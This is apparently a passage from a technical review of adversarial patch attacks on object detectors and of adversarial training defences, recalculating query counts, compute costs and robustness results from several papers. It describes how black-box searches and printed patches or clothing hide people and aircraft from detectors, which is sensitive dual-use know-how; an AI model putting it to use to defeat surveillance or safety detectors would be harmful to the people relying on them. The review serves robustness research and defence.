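| *Patch of Invisibility* | 23.2% | 20.7% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 57.3% |
| NAP, white-box | 16.9% | 14.5% | 36.1% | 35.9% | 86.6% |
| 2019 method, white-box | 8.4% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 43.7% | 85.9% |

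NES over pixels did no better than random search over pixels, as one would expect if its estimates were mostly noise. Reducing the dimension helped a little, since random search over GAN inputs lowered AP on Tiny-YOLOv3 to 68.2%. Using NES over GAN inputs lowered it to 23.2%. Sparse-RS did fairly well without a generator, which suggests that working with blocks of pixels removes much of the difficulty.

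Lapid and Sipper did not test a grey patch, but the two pixel searches look so ineffective that their patches may have roughly the same effect as one. If so, covering people accounts for about 20 of the 77 points that Tiny-YOLOv3 lost.

The 23.2% is also the best result from eight settings, which differed in the number of variants per round and in how strongly the loss rewarded a recognisable picture. The other seven gave between 24.6% and 33.4%, and the mean of all eight was 28.4%. More variants did not consistently improve the result.

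The white-box methods were clearly stronger on Tiny-YOLOv3. Lapid and Sipper write that their attack beat both of them on YOLOv5s and SSD, but their table shows it beating only NAP on YOLOv5s and only the 2019 method on SSD. On L-DETR, it beat both by almost 30 points. The white-box attacks were hardly better than random search there, probably because their default settings did not suit a transformer.

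### What the 110,000 queries include

The budget is 110 variants times 1,000 epochs, so it counts each candidate patch once per epoch. But the algorithm scores every candidate on a set of photographs, and each photograph requires its own forward pass. With 100 photographs, for example, the run would take 11 million detector calls.

The figure of 110,000 also seems too low compared with the white-box method. That many forward passes would take as much computation as 37,000 to 55,000 image passes, less than an ordinary white-box run of 100 epochs on INRIA (61,400). An attack that has to guess which way to change the patch should need at least as much computation as one that can calculate it. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quote, 11 million calls to a paid service would cost about $26,000, compared with $260 for 110,000.

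Reusing a patch on another detector can save some of these queries. The patch made on Tiny-YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv5s to 36.0% without any queries to YOLOv5s, while the best patch made on YOLOv5s itself lowered it to 28.6%.

### A few coloured squares instead of a texture

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of values without a generator. It attacks aircraft detection in aerial images with four small squares of plain colour per aircraft, and searches only for their positions and colours. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, combines them and retains those that lower the detector's score.

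The attack by Guo and colleagues hid 71.5% of 407 aircraft from YOLOv3u, 70.8% from YOLOv5u and 95.1% from Faster R-CNN. Noise patches hid 7.1%, 3.0% and 11.3%, so covering the aircraft explains little of the effect. An earlier black-box attack that optimises a texture hid between 43% and 50%. The comparison matched the size of the image changes, but Guo and colleagues do not say whether it also matched the number of queries.

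They then narrowed the positions further, either by testing each aircraft for sensitive areas before the search or by using one map of these areas for similar aircraft. The table gives success rates for 306 aircraft of one type.

| Where the search may place squares | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the aircraft | 72.2% | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| Areas found for that aircraft | 78.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
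| Mainly areas on the shared map | 77.1% | 75.2% | 99.4% |

Testing every aircraft separately took many extra queries and weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN. The shared map needed far fewer queries per image and improved on the unrestricted search for all three detectors. However, this count excludes the queries used to build the map, which required running the query-intensive search on 306 aircraft. The test used the same number of aircraft, and apparently the same ones, so the success rates do not show how well the map works on new aircraft.

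### PatchBandit: a new patch for every photograph

PatchBandit, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, chooses the position, pixels and size of a patch for one photograph at a time. It picks the position by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over how useful each kind of location is, draws a random sample from it, and tries the location with the highest sampled value. It then updates the pixels with NES, and enlarges the patch if the score stops improving for a while.

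An attack succeeds when the confidence of the photograph's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at or below 0.10. The detector can still report an object, so this criterion is easier to meet than that of a strict hiding attack. For example, one patch changed the detection from a boat with a confidence of 0.91 to a cat with 0.92.

The next table compares the standard version with one that enlarges the patch sooner and one that keeps it at 160 by 160 pixels throughout. Area is the median share of the image that the patch covers. YOLOS is a transformer detector. J is the paper's combined measure, which is supposed to be median queries multiplied by median area. The last column recalculates it that way.

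| Detector | Patch size | Success | Median queries | Area | Published J | Recalculated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Grows | 77.5% | 1,079 | 8.3% | 6.79 | 89.8 |
| YOLOv5 | Grows sooner | 77.7% | 529 | 8.3% | 3.31 | 44.0 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 71.1% | 133 | 14.8% | 1.76 | 19.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Grows | 89.7% | 177 | 0.9% | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Grows sooner | 90.0% | 155 | 2.1% | 0.18 | 3.2 |
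| Faster R-CNN | Fixed | 79.6% | 111 | 14.8% | 1.17 | 16.4 |
| YOLOS | Grows | 59.1% | 290 | 8.3% | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| YOLOS | Grows sooner | 60.8% | 47.5 | 14.8% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| YOLOS | Fixed | 55.4% | 35 | 14.8% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Larger patches generally need fewer queries. On YOLOv5, the fixed patch needed an eighth as many queries as the standard version, but it covered almost twice the area and succeeded less often. A fixed patch of 80 by 80 pixels succeeded on only 48.2% of photographs.

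Growing the patch sooner halved the queries on YOLOv5 without reducing success. The median patch area stayed the same, but the patch has only a few possible sizes, so many patches could have become larger without changing the median. On YOLOS, the median area rose from 8.3% to 14.8%. On Faster R-CNN, a patch covering 0.9% of the image was often enough, so a large fixed patch saved few queries.

None of these results separates the effect of optimising the patch from the effect of covering objects with it. The fixed patch starts as noise and covers about a seventh of the image, and the search favours positions near labelled objects, so the patch could completely hide a small object before any optimisation. Testing an unoptimised noise patch with the same choice of positions would show how often that happens.

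The evidence for clever placement is also mixed. Replacing Thompson sampling with a simpler rule that ignored the content of each location raised the success rate on YOLOv5 slightly, to 78.9%, and reduced the median to 1,013 queries. On Faster R-CNN, it left the success rate almost unchanged but doubled the queries, from 177 to 353. Of these two results, only the one on Faster R-CNN supports the paper's conclusion that placement plays a key role in efficiency.

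The small physical test also adds little. A printed patch made for one bottle caused YOLOv5 to return the wrong class in two views of that bottle. On two other bottles, YOLOv5 still returned "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81 and badly placed boxes, and neither result would count as a success under the paper's own rule.

### Queries or iterations?

The text of the PatchBandit paper gives a median of 49 calls on YOLOv5, while the main results table gives 1,079 queries. A second table also gives 49. The numbers agree if 49 counts iterations, each of which takes 22 queries, with one more query for the original photograph:

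22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079

By the same formula, the fixed patch's 6 iterations take 133 queries. On Faster R-CNN, the standard patch's 8 iterations take 177 queries and the fixed patch's 5 take 111. With random transformations (EoT) added, the reported totals are consistent with 31 queries per iteration instead of 22. That version took a median of 1,582 queries on YOLOv5, so EoT increases the number of queries here as well.

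For YOLOS, both tables give 290, but no whole number of iterations produces 290 in the formula. If 290 is the number of iterations, the standard patch needed about 6,400 queries on YOLOS. This reading would fit its lower success rate, but it is an inference from the other detectors.

The published J is also calculated inconsistently across detectors. For YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, it is queries per success times area per success, where the "queries" are again iterations. For YOLOS, it is the product of the two medians. Recalculating J keeps the order of the three versions within each detector but changes the comparisons between detectors. The published J is about 3.5 times as high for YOLOS as for YOLOv5. After recalculation, it is 3.7 times as high for YOLOv5 as for YOLOS. If the YOLOS counts are also iterations, however, J is about six times as high for YOLOS.

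Even if J were correct, halving the queries would improve it as much as halving the area. A tester who cares how conspicuous a patch is may prefer a smaller one even if it takes ten times as many queries, so it is more useful to report success, area and queries separately.

### One photograph or many

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare their 49 calls with the 110,000 queries of *Patch of Invisibility* and report a saving of more than three orders of magnitude. Using 1,079 queries instead of 49 lowers the ratio from about 2,200 to about 100. Either ratio has little meaning, because PatchBandit optimises a patch for a single image, whereas *Patch of Invisibility* produces a universal patch. At 1,079 queries per photograph, PatchBandit would reach 110,000 queries after 102 photographs. The universal patch needs no further queries for each new photograph, though making it may have taken far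 more than 110,000.

A gradient attack on single photographs is a better comparison for PatchBandit. In the *DynamicPAE* experiments, such an attack lowered AP on INRIA to 11.5% with 32 image passes per photograph when the patch did not have to survive random changes. PatchBandit's 1,079 queries take as much computation as 360 to 540 image passes, which is 11 to 17 times the gradient attack's 32. The detectors, images and definitions of success differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the extra computation an attacker needs without gradients.

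## Adversarial training: what a defender gains from cheaper patches

A defender owns the detector and can compute its gradients, so computation is again measured in image passes. Adversarial training needs many attacked images, and patches that take less computation can help supply them, but so far they have brought little protection against new attacks. When Lee and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on 50 patches from Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), the attack success rate of those patches fell from 0.621 to 0.162, but new patches made against the trained detector still reached 0.588. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, got much better protection against new attacks with a method that adjusts the attack slightly at every training step instead of making finished patches.

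### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the detector's loss small on labelled images. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small even when the images carry the worst patch an attacker could find for those weights:

min over θ, max over p: E[L(f_θ(t(x, p)), y)]

As in the formula for EoT, t pastes the patch p into image x. Here y is the correct set of boxes, so the attacker wants a large loss and the defender a small one.

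Adversarial training against patches is difficult because the most damaging patch depends on the detector's weights, which change at every training step. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, call an exact solution intractable for this reason. Training for 100 epochs on COCO in batches of 16 takes about 730,000 steps. If each step needed a new universal patch, each patch took 61,400 image passes, and each pass took 26 milliseconds, computing the patches would take about 37 years.

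Defenders therefore use one of two approximations. They can make a pool of universal patches in advance and paste a random one into each training image. Or they can attack every batch afresh, taking a few gradient steps on a patch that only has to work on that batch. If each image gets its own patch, the objective becomes

min over θ: E[max over p: L(f_θ(t(x, p)), y)]

The best patch for one image harms detection in that image at least as much as any universal patch does, so a detector that resists the best per-image patches should also resist universal ones. But a few gradient steps rarely find the best patch. In a test by Metzen and colleagues on small photographs, training a classifier against per-image patches raised its accuracy under the strongest universal attack only from 2% to 6%.

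### The cost of a pool and of fresh attacks

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2022 study of a detector that combines four video frames. To generate fresh attacks, they took five gradient steps per batch, with a much larger step size than usual, and training took five times as long as normal. For the pool, they reused universal patches they had made against the undefended detector, adding a random one at each training step with a probability of 50%. Training with the pool took about as long as normal.

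They then made new universal patches against each trained detector. The table gives mAP for cars and pedestrians in nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes.

| Training | Training time | mAP, no patch | mAP, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 27.55% | 0.98% |
| Stored pool of patches | about 1 | 27.24% | 9.13% |
| Five-step patch attacks | 5 | 28.69% | 17.95% |
| Five-step noise attacks on the whole image | 5 | 27.10% | 12.83% |

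The pool restored 31% of the accuracy lost to the patch, while the five-step patch attacks restored 64%. A defender who cannot train for five times as long would therefore still benefit from a pool. Shortening the fresh attacks to one step did not work. With one-step noise attacks, mAP under a new patch was only 2.72%, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic overfitting, where a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones.

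The pool added almost nothing to training time only because the patches already existed. Making each patch took 100 epochs on 26,030 frame sequences, and the detector trained for 100 epochs on 52,060. Making two patches therefore takes as many passes as training the detector once, and making ten would take as many as the five attack steps add over a whole training run.

More generally, let T be the number of passes in an ordinary training run, K the number of attack steps per training step, and c the number of passes needed to make one patch. Fresh attacks add K × T passes and a pool of N patches adds N × c, so they cost the same when

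N = K × T / c

With five attack steps, the break-even pool size depends heavily on the dataset:

| Detector trained on | Passes in one training run | Passes per patch | Break-even pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, 100 epochs | 61,400 | 61,400 | 5 patches |
| nuScenes, 100 epochs | 5.2 million | 2.6 million | 10 patches |
| COCO, 100 epochs, with patches made on INRIA | 11.7 million | 92,100 | 635 patches |

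On a small dataset, making ten ordinary patches already takes more computation than five-step attacks, so reducing the computation per patch would help considerably. On COCO, a defender can make hundreds of ordinary patches before using as much computation as fresh attacks would. Training the detector takes most of the passes there, so making patches more efficiently saves little.

### Patches seen in training and fresh attacks

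Lee and colleagues trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked COCO images. They appear to have pasted each of the 50 IPG patches into 2,345 images, which would give about 117,000 attacked images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, with mAP@.5:.95 falling from 0.470 to 0.468. The next table shows how the detector performed on images with patches. The "before" figures in the second row come from testing the original patches on the original detector.

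| Patch in the test | ASR before training | ASR after | mAP@.5:.95 before | mAP@.5:.95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 patches used in training | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.263 | 0.755 |
| New patches made against the trained detector | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.263 | 0.300 |
| Random noise | 0.525 | 0.178 | 0.348 | – |

The fresh attack undid 93% of the apparent improvement. Lee and colleagues describe the remaining 3.3 points as a significant gain in the detector's inherent robustness. But earlier tests on YOLOv3 showed that single patches can differ by 3.75 points between random seeds, and the paper does not give the number of new patches. The trained detector also found 1.2 points more objects on clean images, which could account for part of the 3.3-point gain.

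The result on the 50 training patches is suspiciously good. The trained detector scored 0.755 on images with a patch and only 0.468 on clean images, even though a patch covers part of an object and should make it harder to detect. The detector may have learned to associate patches with objects, or the test may have included training images. In either case, the ASR of 0.162 does not show that the detector has learned to ignore patches.

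Random noise gave almost the same ASR as the training patches, so the detector had probably learned to respond to noisy squares in general. It might have learned this just as well from random noise, which takes no optimisation, but Lee and colleagues did not train a detector on noise alone. At 4.5 hours per patch, a pool of 50 IPG patches takes about nine days to make, compared with 103 days for the standard method. But a reduction of 3.3 points under fresh attack is a small gain even for nine days of computing.

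A test on stored patches measures whether the detector can handle patterns it was trained on. This is relevant if the likely attacker will print a published patch. An attacker with white-box access can instead optimise a patch against the detector's new weights, and testing resistance to that attack requires optimising new patches in the same way. Two training methods can therefore score equally well on stored patches but leave the detector with very different weaknesses to new ones.

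### One patch, ten patches or hundreds of mixtures

The same problem affects the comparison of patch pools in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*. The researchers trained YOLOv7 person detectors from scratch with one optimised patch, ten optimised patches, or new patches sampled from PCA and from two autoencoders. Each person in the training images had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. The table gives mAP@.5 on INRIA for detectors trained on CrowdHuman. All the tests used the existing 375 patches.

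| Patches in training | No patch | Grey patch | Stored patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| One | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Ten | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| PCA mixtures, 64 components | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Autoencoder samples | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder samples | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Ten patches did about as well as any of the sampled sets, and a single patch came within two points. Ten patches take about 1,000 epochs to make, while the sampled sets require the full stock, which took 38,750 epochs. If these scores measured robustness, the extra computation for the larger stock would be wasted.

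However, the stored patches had been optimised against other weights. They did hardly any more harm than grey ones even to the detector trained without patches, so there was almost nothing to defend against. The detector trained on ten patches scored higher on people with a patch (0.95) than on people without one (0.84). The researchers conclude that detectors trained this way use the patches as guidance to find people.

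This shortcut makes the detector worse at finding people who carry no patch, and an attacker could cause false alarms by pasting patches onto walls. Putting patches on only 5% of the people in training avoided the first problem. The detector trained on ten patches then scored 0.94 without a patch and 0.95 with the stored ones. The study did not optimise new patches against any of the trained detectors, so its finding that a few patches are enough applies only to old patches.

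### Updating the pool during training

Metzen and colleagues combine a pool with fresh attacks. They argue that a detector easily overfits a fixed pool, so their method, meta adversarial training (MAT), keeps changing the stored patches as the detector learns:

1. It picks a stored patch Ξ for each training image.
2. It improves a copy of that patch with a few gradient steps against the current detector, which gives a stronger patch ξ.
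3. It trains the detector on the image with ξ pasted in.
4. It moves the stored patch part of the way towards ξ.

The last step is

Ξ ← (1 − σ)Ξ + σξ

With σ = 0.25, the paper's setting, the stored patch moves a quarter of the way. The detector's weights change only a little between steps, so a patch that worked recently is still a good starting point. AdvDenoise and IPG also start from working patches, but here the detector changes as well. Each stored patch also keeps its own target class and step size, which makes the pool less likely to converge on one pattern.

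The researchers tested MAT on a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector, with a patch that covered only 0.45% of the image. New patches lowered the ordinary detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it detect traffic lights that were not there. With one stored patch and one gradient step per image, MAT raised the mAP under attack to 0.17. Ten stored patches raised it to 0.27 with one step and 0.35 with three. Starting the ten patches from pieces of real photographs instead of noise raised the mAP to 0.38, close to the score without an attack. None of these versions lowered mAP on clean images.

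Using more patches and spending more effort on each both helped, and ten patches were enough for good protection on this task. With three gradient steps per image, training takes about four passes for every one in ordinary training, including those used to make the patches.

Metzen and colleagues' classifier tests also show that a new attack can be too weak to test a defence properly. An older method, which trains the classifier alongside a single changing patch, kept 41% accuracy against new patches that started from random noise, but only 9% against those that started from a piece of a photograph. MAT kept at least 53% against every attack in the test. A defender should therefore try several starting patterns before trusting a result. The 0.588 for IPG may also be an underestimate if all the new patches began as noise.

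### How PBCAT builds its attacks

PBCAT has no pool. Li and colleagues add two kinds of change to each training image: strong changes in small areas on the objects, and faint noise over the whole picture. The attacked image is

x′ = x + M × δ_patch + δ_noise

The mask M is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 255, the patch can change a pixel's value by up to 64, and the noise can change it by up to 4.

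Each object has a 50% chance of carrying a patch. The program places the patch at a random position in the object's box, with positions near the centre more likely. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to infer the box from the patch. The patch starts as a square with sides 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so a person 60 pixels wide and 160 high gets a square about 48 pixels wide. The program divides this square into 64 smaller ones, each 6 pixels wide in this example, and keeps the 32 whose pixels affect the loss most, as measured by their average gradient.

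Training includes the faint noise because clothing can carry a pattern over most of the body, and small patches do not prepare the detector for that. Enlarging the training patches made the results worse, probably because a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it. More generally, *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, strength and loss, which may limit how well it works against other attacks.

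PBCAT saves computation by reusing gradients, an existing technique called FreeAT. A single backward pass through the detector can produce gradients for both the weights and the input pixels. PBCAT uses the weight gradient to improve the detector and the pixel gradient to strengthen the attack. It does this eight times on each batch and goes through the dataset only an eighth as many times, so the total number of passes stays the same. Because both updates come from the same pass, the attack is always computed against the detector's weights from one step earlier.

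Pavlitskaya and colleagues had considered gradient reuse in 2022 but ruled it out because it requires the attack and the training to use the same loss. A hiding attack lowers detection scores, while training compares predicted boxes with labels. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking the training loss itself. The attacks used in training then don't aim specifically at hiding objects, so whether they protect against hiding attacks has to be tested.

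### PBCAT's pass counts and training times

Li and colleagues compare the number of passes PBCAT needs per training step with the number needed by three earlier methods. All three came from work on classifiers, where an image has one object. In the formulas below, n is the number of objects in the image, k the number of attack steps, t the number of position trials or search steps, and p the number of candidate patches. The last column uses invented values of n = 5, k = 10, t = 5 and p = 5.

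| Method | How it chooses the patch | Passes per training step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-LO | tries new positions at every attack step | n × k × (1 + t) | 300 |
| DOA | finds a position first, then optimises the patch | n × (t + k) | 75 |
| MAT | picks the most harmful of several stored patches | n × (p + 1) | 30 |
| PBCAT | keeps the squares with the largest gradients | 1 | 1 |

The table exaggerates PBCAT's advantage. The factor n applies only if the older methods must treat each object separately, but one backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in an image. Metzen and colleagues had already used MAT on a detector with one patch per image, one candidate and three gradient steps, so they needed about four passes per training step however many traffic lights the image contained. PBCAT's count of one also comes from reusing gradients, not from how it chooses squares, and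 the other methods might be able to reuse gradients too.

Li and colleagues trained on eight RTX 3090 cards and compared the measured training times of PBCAT and AdvOD, an earlier method that trains only against faint noise over the whole image.

| Detector | AdvOD | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours | 50% |

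The PBCAT paper attributes most of the increase to choosing the patch areas, which its program does on the CPU instead of the GPUs. The paper does not report how long training without attacks takes, so its claim that PBCAT takes about as long is based on the number of passes.

PBCAT's 48 epochs on COCO take 5.7 million image passes, about as many as optimising 92 universal patches for 100 epochs each on INRIA. The comparison is only approximate because PBCAT uses much larger images. Its Faster R-CNN run took 352 GPU-hours, while making 50 IPG patches took 225 on a newer GPU, not counting any training on them.

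The 352 card-hours do not include the computationally heavy training of the network that PBCAT starts from. Other researchers had already trained that network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to resist attacks. Such networks exist for standard designs like ResNet-50 but not for the custom networks inside YOLO detectors. Li and colleagues considered training one beyond the scope of their work and did not test PBCAT on YOLO. A defender with a YOLO detector would have to train such a network first.

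### What PBCAT achieves under fresh attack

Li and colleagues optimised new attacks against each trained detector. They used Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch method and two methods for clothing: AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that works from many angles, and AdvCaT, which looks like camouflage. The clothing tests used a computer-generated person in front of photographed backgrounds. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP@.5 for people.

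| Training | 2019 patch method | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Randomly chosen small squares and noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT roughly doubled AP under the patch attack and made the detector usable against clothing that had completely defeated it. AP on clean INRIA images fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. The paper reports the AdvTexture result as 60.2% in its main comparison and 63.3% in two tests of individual components, but the difference does not affect the ranking.

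Training on square patches alone protected the detector against new patches no better than ordinary training. Most of the protection came from the faint noise, which no attacker could print. Adding square patches to the noise helped against patches but apparently hurt against clothing, where AdvOD's noise alone did better. Choosing the squares by gradient reversed that loss. For a defender, the design of the attack used in training therefore matters more than whether it resembles the patch the detector must resist.

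The benefit depends on how many squares are kept. Under the 2019 patch method, keeping 30% instead of half lowered AP to 51.3%, and keeping 70% lowered it to 63.0%. Li and colleagues chose half using the same attacks they report in the main results, so the benefit might be smaller against a new kind of attack.

Results varied more on other detectors. On FCOS, AP under the 2019 patch method rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%, while under AdvTexture it rose from zero to 55.1%. On the transformer DN-DETR, AP under the patch method rose from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AdvTexture still reduced it to 16.8%.

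As with IPG, PBCAT looked better against old patches than against new ones. The PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN kept an AP of 90.9% against T-SEA patches made on the undefended detector, compared with 77.6% against the new patches. The two tests used different attacks, so the age of the patches may explain only part of the gap. The gap is still far smaller than the one for the detector trained on IPG patches.

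### Repeated rounds of attack and training

A defender can also train on each new attack as it appears. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, the researchers trained YOLOv10 on patches made against it, then made new patches against the retrained detector and trained again, for five rounds of training in total. They added either one or three new patches per round, and trained either on the latest patches only or on all patches so far. For testing, they made four more patches against each detector and kept them out of training.

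Detectors trained on one new patch per round, without the older ones, stayed vulnerable. On average, the test patches lowered AP@.5:.95 by 0.10 more than grey patches did, from a level of about 0.52. Using three new patches per round helped, but each new detector did worse than the previous one on the patches the previous one had been trained on. Keeping all the older patches in training solved this. Clean accuracy stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 throughout.

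Even the best setting only partly restored the accuracy lost to the newest patches, and the researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Each patch took 3.5 hours, so they had to stop before they could tell whether more rounds would eventually produce a detector that resists new patches.

Making the patches nevertheless took only a small share of the image passes. Five rounds with three patches each need 1.4 million passes to make the patches and about 58 million to train the detector five times. A method that made each patch with a tenth of the passes would reduce the total by about 2%. The saving in hours would probably be larger, because optimising the patches took a long time for the number of passes it used. Fine-tuning the detector for a few epochs in each round, instead of 100, might save far more, but the study did not test this.

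### Variety in a large pool

Zheng and colleagues made the largest collection so far, 94,000 images, by pasting their 94 patches into photographs. Earlier collections had 60 patches in 1,011 images and 25 patches in 9,266. Zheng and colleagues used 60% of their images to retrain three defences that look for patches: Segment and Complete (SAC), *Adversarial YOLO* and NAPGuard. They did not retrain the detector under attack, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense, but these defences also need patches to learn from.

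Retraining raised AP@.5 by an average of 15.1 points across seven kinds of attack. The average gain was 9.6 points for the five kinds already in the collection and 28.7 points for the two kinds of adversarial clothing that were not in it. The second average depends heavily on one result, SAC's improvement from 4.2% to 71.3%. On the same clothing, *Adversarial YOLO* improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

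The gain on unfamiliar clothing is better evidence than a gain on known patches would be, but the researchers did not make new attacks against the retrained defences. In separate tests on the original versions, attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them, and SAC was one of the easiest to bypass. Retraining on a larger set may not have made the defences any harder to bypass with such attacks.

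Zheng and colleagues also suggest why variety matters. Before retraining, most defences did little against natural-looking patches. SAC, for example, left AP under NAP patches at 73.5%, the same as with no defence. Earlier researchers had attributed this to differences in fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking and ordinary patches differed little in fine detail and much more in the overall statistics of the pictures. By that measure, ordinary patches from different methods were close to each other, and natural-looking ones were further away.

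By that measure, 50 IPG patches or hundreds of PCA mixtures may add less variety than a few patches from different kinds of attack, because they all come from one loss and one detector. But Zheng and colleagues did not train on smaller subsets, so their results do not separate the effect of using 94 patches from that of using 13 attack methods.

### Random patches in place of optimised ones

*ARMOR* defends detectors for aerial images without optimising any patches. During training, it pastes squares of random pixels onto cars, with new pixels in every epoch, so making the patches takes no image passes. It also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, which teaches the detector to rely on the cars and not on their surroundings. A detector trained only on such images could learn to report any area that isn't black, so the last phase of training adds the original photographs back.

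The method is meant for defenders with fewer than 1,000 labelled images and needs no labels beyond those for ordinary training. The researchers tested it against patches made without knowledge of the defence and patches optimised against the defended detector. They report confidence scores up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, while confidence on clean images stayed above 0.90.

That gain comes from random patches and blacked-out backgrounds together, so random patches alone might not be enough. Even so, the result means any study of patches optimised with less compute needs random patches as a control. A defender gains nothing by spending nine days making 50 patches if they protect a detector no better than random squares do.
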